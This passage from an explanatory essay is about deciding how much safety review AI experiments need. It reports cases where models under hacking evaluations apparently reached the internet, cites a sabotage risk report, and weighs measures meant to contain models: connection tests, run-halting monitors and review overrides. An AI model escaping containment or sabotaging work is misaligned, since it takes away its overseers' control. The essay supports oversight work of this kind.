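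Rating every model version from scratch would be slow for a company that produces many. In a 2025 report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, and argued that the rating also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An experiment form could define that scope with a set of test results. The rating would carry over to a new version that does no worse on the tests than the old one, and someone would have to reassess any version that does worse.

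Even 150 simulated runs without a harmful action would rule out only rates above about 2%, which is far from showing that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000. Anthropic also did not learn from its pre-release checks that its models could behave this badly, because it had never tested them on an impossible hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

### Cost, delay and the case for a first filter

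All of this takes time, and delaying a safety test has its own risks. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found signs that models had reached the internet. Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a long pause could leave them knowing less about a more capable model. Tests on a closed network are also less realistic, so they may underestimate what a model can do.

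Expected loss helps the company decide how much review is worthwhile. Suppose a review costs $2,000 in staff time and delay. A review of experiment A pays for itself only if it removes at least a third of the risk. A review of B has to remove only 0.2% of the risk, or 20% if the chance of an escape is really 1 in 100,000. The company should therefore review B and probably leave A alone, which is the opposite of what the linear table suggests.

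The measures also differ in value. A connection test and a monitor that halts the run would probably have stopped most of the incidents that began with a configuration error. An override would have sent the exercises to reviewers, but the reviewers might have approved them after reading that the network was isolated. New ratings for each version would have helped little if they relied on the tests Anthropic had at the time. A small research group that can't adopt the full list should start with the connection test.

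A matrix can still be useful as a filter, because a large developer may run far more experiments than anyone could review. The American Chemical Society wanted its tools to be easy to use and adaptable to a rapid pace, and AI research moves faster than most chemistry. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a week. If 2% trigger the override, reviewers can manage the 20 they have to read, but if half do, they will probably approve most of the 500 without reading them.

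As in a laboratory, the override comes before the matrix. It should depend on facts people can check, such as whether the model has tools, which safeguards are off and what the model could reach if the isolation failed. Experiment B would go to a reviewer without anyone having to guess whether the chance of an escape was 0.1% or 0.001%.

The matrix could then handle the remaining experiments, like A. Corrupted files and wasted computing time are common enough that a team knows roughly how likely they are, and the worst outcome is a bill the company can pay. A wrong rating for one of these experiments costs a few thousand dollars, and the team will soon discover the mistake.
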